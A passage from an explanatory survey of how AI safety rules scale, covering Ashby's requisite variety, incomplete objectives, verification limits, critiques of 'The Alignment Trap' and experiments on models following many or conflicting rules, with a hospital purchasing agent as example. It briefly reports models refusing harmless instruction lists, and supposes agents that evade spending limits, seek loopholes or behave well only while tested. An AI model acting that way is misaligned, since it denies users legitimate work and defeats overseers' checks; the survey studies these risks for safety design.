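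Designers can also write one rule that covers many pairs, so the number of interactions can grow much faster than the number of rules. Suppose 12 of the 40 tools read confidential data and 8 others can send something outside the hospital. A single rule covers all 96 dangerous pairs: once the agent has read confidential data, it may send nothing outside without a person's approval. To apply the rule, somebody has to label 40 tools instead of judging 780 pairs. The rule will fail if somebody labels a tool wrongly, and it will also delay harmless messages, such as a contract sent to the hospital's own lawyers.

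Spera's model fits harms that come from having too many capabilities. In the model, removing a tool can never make a safe system unsafe. That is reasonable for leaks but not for the hospital's rule 6, which requires keeping three days' supply of every critical item. An agent may break rule 6 because it has lost access to the stock database.

### Disturbances and responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby turned requisite variety into a numerical bound. He described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes, where each row stands for a disturbance from the outside world and each column for a response by the regulator. A disturbance determines the row, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome.

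Ashby then assumed that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 disturbances and 50 responses. Any one outcome occurs at most once in each of the 50 columns, so the regulator can produce it for at most 50 disturbances. It must therefore allow at least 1,000/50 = 20 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator will fail for at least 950 of the 1,000 disturbances, whichever responses it chooses.

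With r disturbances and c responses, the number of outcomes is at least r/c. Ashby usually measured variety as a logarithm, so in his terms the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. To hold the outcome constant against ten times as many disturbances, the regulator needs ten times as many responses. If this applied to every safety rule, hand-written designs would scale poorly, because someone would have to write a new response for every new kind of situation.

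Ashby's bound doesn't apply to every safety rule, because it assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, and that assumption often fails. Suppose the policy engine can stop any order, and stopping an order always leaves the hospital's money where it was. The "stop" column then contains the same safe outcome 1,000 times, so that single response is enough to keep the money safe from all 1,000 disturbances. Ashby also gave a weaker bound for tables with repetition. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the number of outcomes is at least r/(k × c). With 1,000 disturbances, 50 responses and k = 1,000, the formula gives 1,000/(1,000 × 50) = 0.02, which implies only that there is at least one outcome, as there is in any system.

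Ashby's examples include both kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell makes many different blows and bites harmless, with no need to tell them apart. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent closely and find a parry for each attack. A policy engine that blocks everything by default works like the shell. A stockpile can have a similar effect. If the hospital keeps ten days' supply of gloves, every delay shorter than ten days has the same outcome, and nobody needs a separate plan for each. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later account of Ashby's principle, subtracts a term for such buffering from the variety a regulator must handle.

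Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the principle "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to control a system. Ashby might have accepted part of this, since he wrote that his law is about how a table can be arranged and does not depend on experiment. Finding out whether the table for a particular hospital repeats its outcomes does require studying the hospital.

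*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the condition and states that complete control requires a regulator with at least as much variety as its environment. It concludes that an agent needs enough distinct actions, and enough distinct internal states, to match that variety. This is plausible for doing a job well, because a purchasing agent has to respond differently to a recall and a price rise. It is too strong as a requirement on safety limits, because a limit can block the purchase in both cases without distinguishing them.

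Stopping works only where it leads to a safe state. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot safely stop. In the hospital, stopping satisfies the prohibitions on overspending and on unapproved suppliers. It does not satisfy rule 6, because a hospital that stops every order for a critical drug will run out. Keeping the drug in stock requires different responses to a strike, a recall and a flu wave. Under Ashby's bound, duties therefore require a wider range of responses than prohibitions do.

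A useful engine also has to distinguish good orders from bad ones. Ashby showed that the information a regulator receives limits how well it can regulate. An engine that checks each order separately cannot distinguish three ordinary $4,000 purchases from a $12,000 purchase that the agent has split into three. A record of recent orders would help the engine do this, but a larger set of responses would not.

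Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that variety depends on time as well as strength. A powerful heating system will not keep a room comfortable if its thermostat measures the temperature once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, because a heater that never runs at full power might as well be a smaller one. Similarly, if a monitor can stop any order but checks only once an hour, an agent that places thousands of orders an hour can spend a great deal between checks.

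### What an objective leaves out

An AI system that pursues a goal may search for the outcomes its instructions failed to rule out, whereas Ashby's disturbances arrive whether or not anybody wants them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analysed this problem for systems that maximise a written objective. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective mentions only some of them. The model is a mathematical counterpart to the comparison with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*.

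Their main example is a system that ranks posts on a website. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total value is their sum, A + B + C + D. The attributes draw on the same limited attention and space, which the model represents as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward the system only for A + B.

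Suppose the site begins with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. The squares add up to 100, which is the limit, and the total value is 16. To raise A and B, the system has to take resources from C and D. When all four reach 5, the total value is 20, the highest the limit allows. But the objective, A plus B, is then only 10, and the system can still increase it. The objective reaches its maximum of about 14.1 when A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are zero. The total value is then also about 14.1, less than at the start. A weak optimiser that stopped when all four were at 5 would have left people better off than at the start, while a stronger one with the same objective leaves them worse off.

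Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. They assume that a system pushes a fixed objective as high as it can go, and that the objective omits at least one attribute people care about. They also require that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources, than the last. Then, for any level of total value, however low, full optimisation will eventually push the total below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true for any method of optimisation. In the website example, the loss is limited because C and D cannot fall below zero.

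The theorem describes where optimisation ends, so designers can't use it to predict when the decline will begin, and a system that stops early may never reach that point. The model also assumes that the system has one unchanging objective, and an agent built on a language model may not have one. Finally, it assumes that the attributes compete for resources, which they don't always do. For example, the cheapest supplier may also be the most reliable.

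The result is about objectives, but it also matters for hand-written limits. A rule such as "keep three days' supply" puts a floor under an attribute that the objective might omit. If the hospital rewards its agent for low spending, rule 6 prevents the agent from saving money by letting critical stock run out. Enough of these floors can bound the loss. But the theorem still applies if one omitted attribute, such as the hospital's reputation with its suppliers, can fall far enough. Even a list of 50 floors that each work very well may therefore give the hospital no protection against a kind of loss that isn't on the list.

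Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the system keeps every attribute that the objective does not mention at its current level. Any increase in the objective would then be a real gain, because nothing else could get worse. However, the system would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult.

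People could instead update the objective at regular intervals. In the model, the system can always do harm before the next update by destroying something valuable for a negligible gain, so in the worst case the best choice is to switch it off immediately. If the system never wastes resources in this way, people can do better by choosing, at each update, the attributes that matter most to them then. The system then improves the total value as long as the world doesn't change too much before the next update. If the system changes the world ten times as fast, people have to review its objective ten times as often, even if the hospital adds no tools. The guarantee of improvement also requires that the system not interfere with the updates.

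Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the system holds the unmentioned attributes fixed, and people keep redirecting it to trade the attribute they value least at the margin for the one they value most, the process converges to the best state available. All this assumes that people can observe the world and know what they value at each step, which is difficult when the omitted attribute is hard to measure.

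### The cost of checking

Even with an adequate set of rules, somebody has to check that a system obeys them. Suppose a program keeps track of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 20 items is in stock. It has 2^20, or about a million, possible states. With 40 facts, it would have about a trillion. A checker that examines a million states a second would need about a second for 20 facts, 13 days for 40, and more than 36,000 years for 60. Engineers call this state explosion. Verification software reduces the work by treating large groups of states at once. This works when the design is regular enough for the states to fall into such groups.

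In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved another limit that computing power cannot remove. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a detector could always tell whether a program pays a fraudster. Given any program P, one could write a new program that first simulates P and then pays the fraudster. The new program pays him only if P finishes, so the detector could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

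Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every program in a general-purpose language. A hospital doesn't need one. It can require its policy engine to use a restricted language without open-ended loops, in which every rule finishes after a known number of steps. It can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and reject any program that gets this answer. Some safe programs will be rejected, but the hospital can rewrite them in a simpler form. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can check arbitrary software after the fact, and to design software so that people can check it.

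A neural network of fixed size finishes after a known number of steps, so the question is how long it takes to check. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is either on or off. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the verification program Reluplex, proved that determining whether such a network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network, but no known method always finds such an input, or shows that none exists, in a reasonable time as networks grow.

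NP-completeness describes only the hardest cases. Reluplex and its successors exploit the structure of particular networks and often finish far sooner than the number of patterns would suggest. Researchers compare such programs in a regular competition called VNN-COMP, where a typical task is to prove that no small change to an image can alter the label a network gives it. A set of inequalities can express that property precisely. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this agent will never help a supplier defraud the hospital", so verifying a language model in that sense would be difficult even with unlimited computing power.

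A filter around the model avoids the need to verify the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways. A limit on actions, such as the $5,000 cap, does not have to make that distinction, because it blocks a $6,000 order whether the prompt was harmful or harmless.

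### The assumptions of *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws the most sweeping conclusion from results of this kind. Yao argues that it is impossible to make highly capable AI safe through machine learning, and presents supporting results from geometry, complexity theory, statistics and information theory. The argument starts from what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task. But teaching a model to be safe requires examples that cover every rule, and producing those examples requires the same list.

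The last step is not justified. A pharmacist can recognise a suspicious order without having listed every kind beforehand, and can therefore supply examples that go beyond any written list. Those examples may still miss an important case, which would make learned safety uncertain but would not show that it is logically impossible.

One of Yao's information-theoretic results also relies on too strong an assumption. Yao assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe, and concludes that safe behaviours are a vanishingly small fraction of the total. Most jobs can be done safely in many ways. A hospital, for example, can buy gloves from any of several honest suppliers. Training also doesn't pick a system at random. Networks that play chess well are a tiny fraction of all possible networks, yet developers routinely find them.

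The complexity argument is more serious and rests on explicit assumptions. Yao counts a system as safe only if it causes no catastrophe for any possible input. As a system becomes more capable, it could do more damage, so society tolerates a lower probability of catastrophe. Yao concludes that the tolerated error must approach zero, but this doesn't follow from a falling tolerance alone. A tolerance of 1% plus 1/C keeps falling as capability C grows, yet never drops below 1%. Yao's proof also needs the potential damage to grow without limit and the tolerated probability to approach zero as a result. Those assumptions are reasonable for a system that might end civilisation. But a purchasing agent with a weekly limit of $40,000 can do only limited damage to the hospital's budget, however capable it is, provided the limit holds.

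Yao proves that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete, and says that the difficulty remains when people tolerate a small error rate. But the theorem for non-zero error rates applies only if the tolerated rate is below the smallest error rate an imperfect system could have, so only a perfect system would pass. If a system has 40 yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally likely, one bad combination gives an error rate of about 1 in 1.1 trillion. A tolerance of 1 in a billion is higher than that, so the theorem does not apply.

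Yao nevertheless argues that high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most 1 in a billion, and that this rate falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion. With equally likely inputs, 1 in a billion is below the smallest possible nonzero error rate only for systems with fewer than 30 yes-or-no inputs. The largest of these has about 537 million input combinations, which a computer could check in about nine minutes at a million per second.

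If some error is tolerable, the hospital can also test the system on random samples. About 3 billion independent tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in a billion, regardless of the system's size. That is a lot of testing, especially if the hospital has to repeat it for every new model, but unlike checking every input of a large system, it is possible.

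Yao's best reply is that averages mislead when the system itself looks for rare cases. A highly capable system with the wrong goal may search for the input or loophole that random tests missed, or behave well during tests and badly afterwards. At 1,000 decisions a second, even an error rate of 1 in a billion produces a failure about every 12 days. Sampling supports claims only about conditions like those tested, as with Byrnes's car on its indoor track. Worst-case analysis is therefore appropriate where an adversary chooses the inputs or a single failure would be irreversible, but excessive for a purchasing error that the hospital can reverse with a phone call.

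Even if one accepts all of Yao's assumptions, the argument concerns verifying very expressive models as a whole. Yao lists limiting a system's expressive power as one way to keep verification feasible. A small policy engine or a simple fallback already works this way, although its guarantee covers only the actions that pass through it.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The main reply to these results about computational difficulty is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose the hospital has to choose which of 40 possible orders to place, while staying within its budget and keeping every critical item in stock. There are about a trillion possible plans, and in bad cases a computer may have to search a large share of them. But if an agent proposes one plan, a simple program can add up the prices and check the stock levels almost instantly. This check works regardless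 of how the agent found the plan or whether anyone trusts the agent.

Proofs work in the same way, because a small program can check each step mechanically. In Spera's system of combination rules, for example, a list of the rules that lead from a set of tools to some result serves as a certificate, which anyone can confirm by applying the rules in order. A hospital could refuse any action or software update that arrives without a valid certificate. The AI would then have to find the certificate, while the checker could stay as simple as before.

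This asymmetry has a limit. A single example can prove that a good plan exists or that a network can fail, but proving that no bad input exists requires ruling out every possibility. For coNP-complete problems, most computer scientists believe that some true statements of this kind have no short proof, though nobody has proved this. A powerful prover would not help much if the shortest proof were too long to read.

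Engineers can often avoid such cases by choosing a design that has a short proof. Suppose a gateway enforces the hospital's limit of $40,000 a week by tracking the week's total and allowing an order only if the new total would be within the limit. The total starts the week at zero, and every order the gateway allows keeps it within the limit, so no sequence of orders can exceed the limit. This proof has only two steps, and it covers an enormous number of possible sequences without examining them one by one. An invariant is a condition that every step preserves, such as the total staying within the limit. Proofs about real software usually need many invariants that support one another, and people have found these proofs laborious to write.

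As with the proof about drug stocks, the guarantee still holds if the model inside the agent changes, but only while every way of spending money goes through the gateway. If the hospital later gives the agent a tool for signing contracts, the agent could commit $100,000 without placing an order. The proof would still be valid for orders, but somebody would have to notice the new route and make the gateway count contracts too.

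## Experiments that give models many rules or conflicting ones

A rule that no gateway enforces works only when the model follows it. The hospital could put its rules in the agent's prompt, the text a model reads before it starts work, and add a few more with each new tool. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well models follow such lists as the lists get longer. Others have looked for situations where a developer's principles conflict with each other.

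### Keyword tests with up to 5,000 instructions

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues used a test called IFScale, which asked 20 models to write a business report while following 10 to 500 instructions. Each instruction named one exact word that the report had to include, such as "accountability", and a program searched each report for the words. With 500 instructions, even the best models included only 68% of the words.

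Accuracy declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason in text before they answer, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 instructions or more and then got worse. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku fell quickly and levelled off at 7% to 15%. On long lists, models mostly left words out instead of using a variant such as "accountable". With 150 to 200 instructions, they were also more likely to miss words near the end of the list. Putting the most important rules first may therefore help, but the difference between early and late words faded on much longer lists, where models missed words throughout.

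A year later, new models included all 500 words, according to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post from about May 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar results. It then made the lists longer, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 instructions and missed nearly half at 2,000. At 5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half and GPT-5.5 included 99%.

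The new models also failed in new ways. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer. Even after Arize removed dangerous-sounding words, it had to retry many requests. Arize believes that certain combinations of words set off a safety filter, and that longer lists were more likely to contain one. If Arize is right, lengthening a list of harmless instructions made a separate safeguard block legitimate work.

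These results count against any claim that models can follow only a fixed number of rules, because the limit rose about tenfold in a year. Even so, a report that contains 99% of 5,000 required words omits 50 of them. Arize describes the results as evidence that long instruction files are practical, but doesn't claim that models will follow every kind of instruction in them.

### The arithmetic of following every rule

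A hospital needs its agent to obey all the rules that apply to an order, so an average of 99% may be too low there, though it may be excellent for keywords. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it follows all of 10 rules about 90% of the time and all of 100 rules about 37% of the time.

If the hospital's rulebook grew in proportion to its tools, to 133 rules, the agent would follow all of them about 26% of the time. With one rule for each of the 780 pairs of tools, it would follow all of them about 0.04% of the time. To follow every rule as often as it did with 10, the agent would need a failure rate per rule that fell as fast as the number of rules grew. With 780 rules, it would have to break each one about once in 7,800 times instead of once in 100.

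In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction. They gave models writing tasks with up to ten compatible rules, about things like length, bullet points and capital letters, and programming tasks with up to six style rules. They first measured how often a model followed each rule on its own, then multiplied these rates to predict how often it would follow all of them. For ten writing rules, the prediction was wrong by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they instead used the rates at which the model followed each rule with the other nine present.

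So multiplication works well, but p changes as rules are added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed a limit on the length of each line of code 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when it was given with five others. A hospital that tested its rules one at a time could therefore badly misjudge how often a model would obey them together.

Testing every combination would not be necessary, however. Harada and colleagues fitted a simple statistical curve to results with up to nine rules, and the curve predicted the success rate for ten with an average error of 3 points. In the writing tasks, about 500 test answers were enough for a stable estimate. These results are encouraging given the trillion combinations that 40 tools can form, but they apply only to rules much like those in the sample.

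In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested newer models on longer lists. Eliav asked each model to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five rules appeared in every list. They set the word count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each list length, and the table gives the percentage of essays that met every rule.

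| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or 160 rules, no essay by any model met them all. If Claude Sonnet 5's failures were independent, the formula implies that p, the rate at which it followed each rule, fell from about 99.4% with 10 rules to 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. This happened even though the average rule was easier on the longer lists, where the extra rules were simpler than the five fixed ones. But some of the decline may come from the task itself, since a short essay has to fit more required words as the list grows.

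Eliav's paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also compared ways of presenting the rules. Writing them as a list, a table, prose or plain text made no consistent difference, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables at 40 rules or more. Moving the rules from the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. A hospital that replaced its model might therefore have to rearrange its prompt and test it again, even if the rules stayed the same.

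### Averages and shared failures

The formula can mislead when p is an average over different models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules at a time. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 41% of the time on average. The formula gives a 0.08% chance of following all eight, but the models did so 5.7% of the time.

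The main reason is probably that the average mixes strong and weak models. Suppose one model follows each rule 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their average is 50%, and a model that followed each rule 50% of the time would follow all eight in 0.4% of its answers. But the strong model follows all eight in 43% of its answers and the weak one almost never does, so their average is about 21.5%. A hospital should use figures for the model it intends to deploy and for its own rules.

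Vasileva found that failures on different rules were almost independent within each model. The average correlation between failures on two rules was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always fail together. Most of this correlation arose because some rules depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, an essay with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the count.

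A different version of the study included tasks in which models selected objects in a picture. There Vasileva measured a correlation of 0.89 between failures, because a model that misperceived the scene broke many rules at once. Since its errors are concentrated in fewer answers, a model is more likely to obey every rule than the formula predicts. But a misperception can also lead to a common-cause failure. If the hospital's agent misreads a drug's name, it may skip the pharmacist's approval, check the wrong expiry date and order something already in stock.

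### Why a count of rules is not enough

GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 required words in Arize's test, but in Vasileva's main study it met every rule less than half the time once there were seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. The tests count success differently, and Vasileva's rules were much harder. They included avoiding a common letter throughout, making each sentence longer than the one before, and writing a sentence that correctly stated its own word count.

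Each added rule reduced compliance with rules about a text's structure about twice as much as compliance with rules about individual words. Models had the most trouble with rules they had to keep track of while writing. Planning the answer first did not change how many rules a model could handle. Letting it correct its own draft, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by only one or two.

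Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tries to define a standard unit for instruction load. A model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. Each replacement is either right or wrong and doesn't depend on the others, so the rules should be about equally hard. Kutomanov defines a model's capacity as the largest number of rules it can receive and still make a chosen share of the replacements correctly, and calculates a margin of error for that number.

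Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini handled about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. Its capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules when the text was packed as densely as possible with words to replace. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. The method would be more useful if others repeated it on successive models, because the results would show whether capacity was growing faster than the rulebooks people wrote.

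Uniform rules are easy to count, but few real rules resemble them. *AGENTIF* (2025) uses instructions from actual agent applications, which average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each. The constraints cover format, tool descriptions and "if this, then that" conditions. According to Kutomanov's review of the field, even the best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of the instructions. If failures were independent, that would correspond to following each constraint about 90% of the time. The models are now old, but the low rate at only 12 constraints suggests that keyword tests make the problem look easier than it is in practice.

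### Format rules and safety rules

Most of the rules in these experiments concern the form of a text because a program can easily check form. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) lists 24 rules, such as writing everything in lower case, avoiding question marks and ending with a summary line. Its experiments left out two of the rules, one requiring a metaphor and the other a counterargument, because checking them would have required a language model as judge.

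Such judges can overstate how often a model follows its rules, which is a good reason to avoid them. Harada and colleagues used both a program and GPT-4o to check answers subject to ten rules. According to the program, 21% of the answers met all ten, but GPT-4o accepted 66%. If the hospital used a similar judge to check whether its agent followed a long policy, it could miss most of the decline in compliance.

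It is unclear whether models follow safety rules more reliably than format rules. Developers train models specifically on safety, which may make safety rules more robust than an arbitrary ban on a letter. But safety rules often require judgment, and an agent may gain something by breaking them. A purchasing agent told to obtain gloves quickly can finish sooner by evading its spending limit, while a model writing an essay gains little by using a banned exclamation mark. The keyword tests measure the mistakes models make when given many rules, but they don't include an incentive to break one.

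Many safety rules are prohibitions, which may be easier to keep than requirements. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow format rules while solving other problems. The harder work reduced compliance by 2% to 21%, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements at the end of an answer fell most. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% to 100%. On this evidence, a model busy with other work would obey "send no patient data to suppliers" more reliably than "finish by recording the delivery date", though a ban on a word is much simpler to obey than a ban on revealing information.

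### Long documents with few relevant rules

A long rulebook may still be manageable if only a few of its rules apply at any moment. An order for surgical gloves might involve only 6 of the hospital's 133 rules, such as those on price, supplier and delivery address. If the agent obeys each rule 99% of the time, it would obey all 6 on about 94% of orders, compared with 26% if all 133 applied. About 59 of every 1,000 orders would still break a rule, which may be too many.

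Programmers often keep a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the rest of a long file makes an agent less likely to follow a given instruction. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and checked whether it followed one simple rule, that every new or modified function (a self-contained piece of a program) had to begin with a particular comment.

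Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on compliance with this rule, and neither did adding a second file that told the agent never to put such comments inside functions. For both changes, the data were 10 to 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. McMillan also found no detectable effect from moving the rule within the file or splitting the instructions among several files, but the evidence there was too weak to rule out an effect. The agent's task mattered more, with compliance differing by 26 percentage points between two of the tasks.

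This result gives some support to long specifications, since the extra text did not make the agent ignore the rule being measured. But McMillan did not check whether the agent also followed the surrounding instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an agent can follow 500 lines at once. McMillan also deliberately chose a trivial rule, and the agent needed no judgment to see that it applied.

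The odds that the agent included the comment did fall as it worked, by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. The decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and McMillan looked for it only after seeing the data. But Kutomanov cites a similar pattern in conversations from SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to follow instructions for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one instruction and by more than 38% with several. An agent that obeys the hospital's rules on its first order may be less reliable by its hundredth, unless the hospital restarts it or repeats the rules.

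### Finding conflicts in behaviour documents

Rules in longer lists are also more likely to conflict. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) attribute much of the decline in compliance with up to ten instructions to such conflicts. They built a tool that scores how much instructions conflict, so a developer can check how a new instruction will affect the old ones. They also added a step that repairs an answer after the model has written it, which improved compliance by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

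Conflicts are harder to find in a behaviour document, whose principles may seem compatible until an unusual request makes them conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated such requests automatically. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they asked a model to write a request that made the two values conflict, then made versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Following this request conflicts with giving sound business advice.

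The researchers gave over 300,000 of these scenarios to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each one, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it, and scored the models' answers from 0 to 6 on that range. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the models' scores. At least one pair of models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged markedly in more than 70,000.

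Disagreement between models is more informative about a document when one developer trains them all towards it than when they come from companies that want different behaviour. If the document clearly settles a request, models trained towards it should give similar answers. If they don't, the document may be silent, ambiguous or contradictory, or training may have failed in some of the models, so disagreement alone does not prove that the document is defective.

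To distinguish these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. If the five answers differ widely and the judges reject them all, there may be no answer that satisfies the document. The judges rejected all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement and 0.7% of those with the lowest. In one type of conflict, a request might have been dangerous but might also have served legitimate research, so helping could break the safety rules and refusing could break the instruction to assume good intentions.

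A second kind of gap appeared when the judges accepted every answer. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon from household items for self-defence. All five models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges treated both kinds of refusal as compliant, so the document did not distinguish a useful refusal from an unhelpful one.

The percentages depend heavily on the judges. The 9.7% figure counts answers that at least two of the three judges rated "unacceptable", which includes answers they called ambiguous. Counting every answer that even one judge rated unacceptable raises the figure to 49.4%. The judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues examined the disputed cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the document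 rather than carelessness. In one case, a model planned a home science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge saw no false statement in the plan, while another thought the omissions violated the requirement of factual accuracy.

That supports the finding of ambiguity, but it also weakens the count of violations, since judges who can't agree on what the document means can't reliably determine what violates it. The figures also don't estimate how often ordinary users run into a gap, because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts. Even in the group with the most disagreement, a majority of judges accepted at least one answer in about 90% of scenarios.

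Looking for disagreement between models also misses errors that they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this violated the Model Spec's commitment to present any point of view, although the refusal fits its emphasis on accuracy. Models with similar training can agree even where the Model Spec is unclear, so their agreement is weak evidence that its rules are sound.

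The method is still an easy way for people who maintain such documents to find problems. It can search far more situations than a committee could think of, and it doesn't need a list of gaps to start from. But someone must decide which principle should prevail in each kind of conflict, and each clarification may create new conflicts.

### Rules that models write

In the 2025 paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models generate constitutions, or sets of written rules, for robots. The models worked from material such as hospital injury reports, and an automatic process then amended the rules to add nuance. The best generated constitution led to the desired judgment in 84.3% of the test cases, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

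This result is useful for coverage because accident records can suggest hazards an engineer would not have thought of. However, about one judgment in six is still wrong, and the rules are only as complete as the situations the models generated them from. People may also find it harder to know why each rule is there if a machine writes and amends the text. The hospital would save time drafting rules but might need more time to review them, particularly if they were numerous or very specific.

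### Rules in a prompt and rules in training

Most of these experiments put the rules in a prompt, but developers use behaviour documents mainly to train models. A trained model doesn't have to find the relevant sentence in a long text, so its compliance might decline more slowly as the document grows. But it might also blend several rules into a vague tendency that fails in unusual cases. In Zhang and colleagues' study, OpenAI models trained towards one document did not behave uniformly, but the study does not show whether a prompt would have worked better.

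Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Mind the Gap*. They asked models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They then put each model's ranking in its system prompt and gave it dilemmas in which the values conflicted. The prompt rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking and often moved them further away, including for every Claude model they tested. They cite earlier work in which a similar prompt improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

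A prompt therefore seems a weak way to make a model follow a long ranking of priorities. But the experiment was about broad values, and a spending limit is much easier to apply than an instruction to rank privacy above creativity. Forcing a model to choose between two actions may also exaggerate its preferences, since many models preferred to answer "depends" when they could.

Training can improve how well models follow rules in a prompt. Kutomanov cites work in which developers rewarded Llama 4 Maverick only when an answer met a whole list of criteria, which raised its score by 6.7 points. This result does not show how well a model would remember the rules if they were no longer in the prompt. A direct test would give one copy of a model a rulebook in its prompt, train another copy on the same rulebook, and compare their violations as the number of rules increased from 10 to several hundred.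 None of these studies made that comparison. The hospital's choice would also depend on how often its rules changed, because staff can edit a prompt in minutes, while changing trained behaviour requires more training and testing.

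## Experiments with limits enforced outside the model

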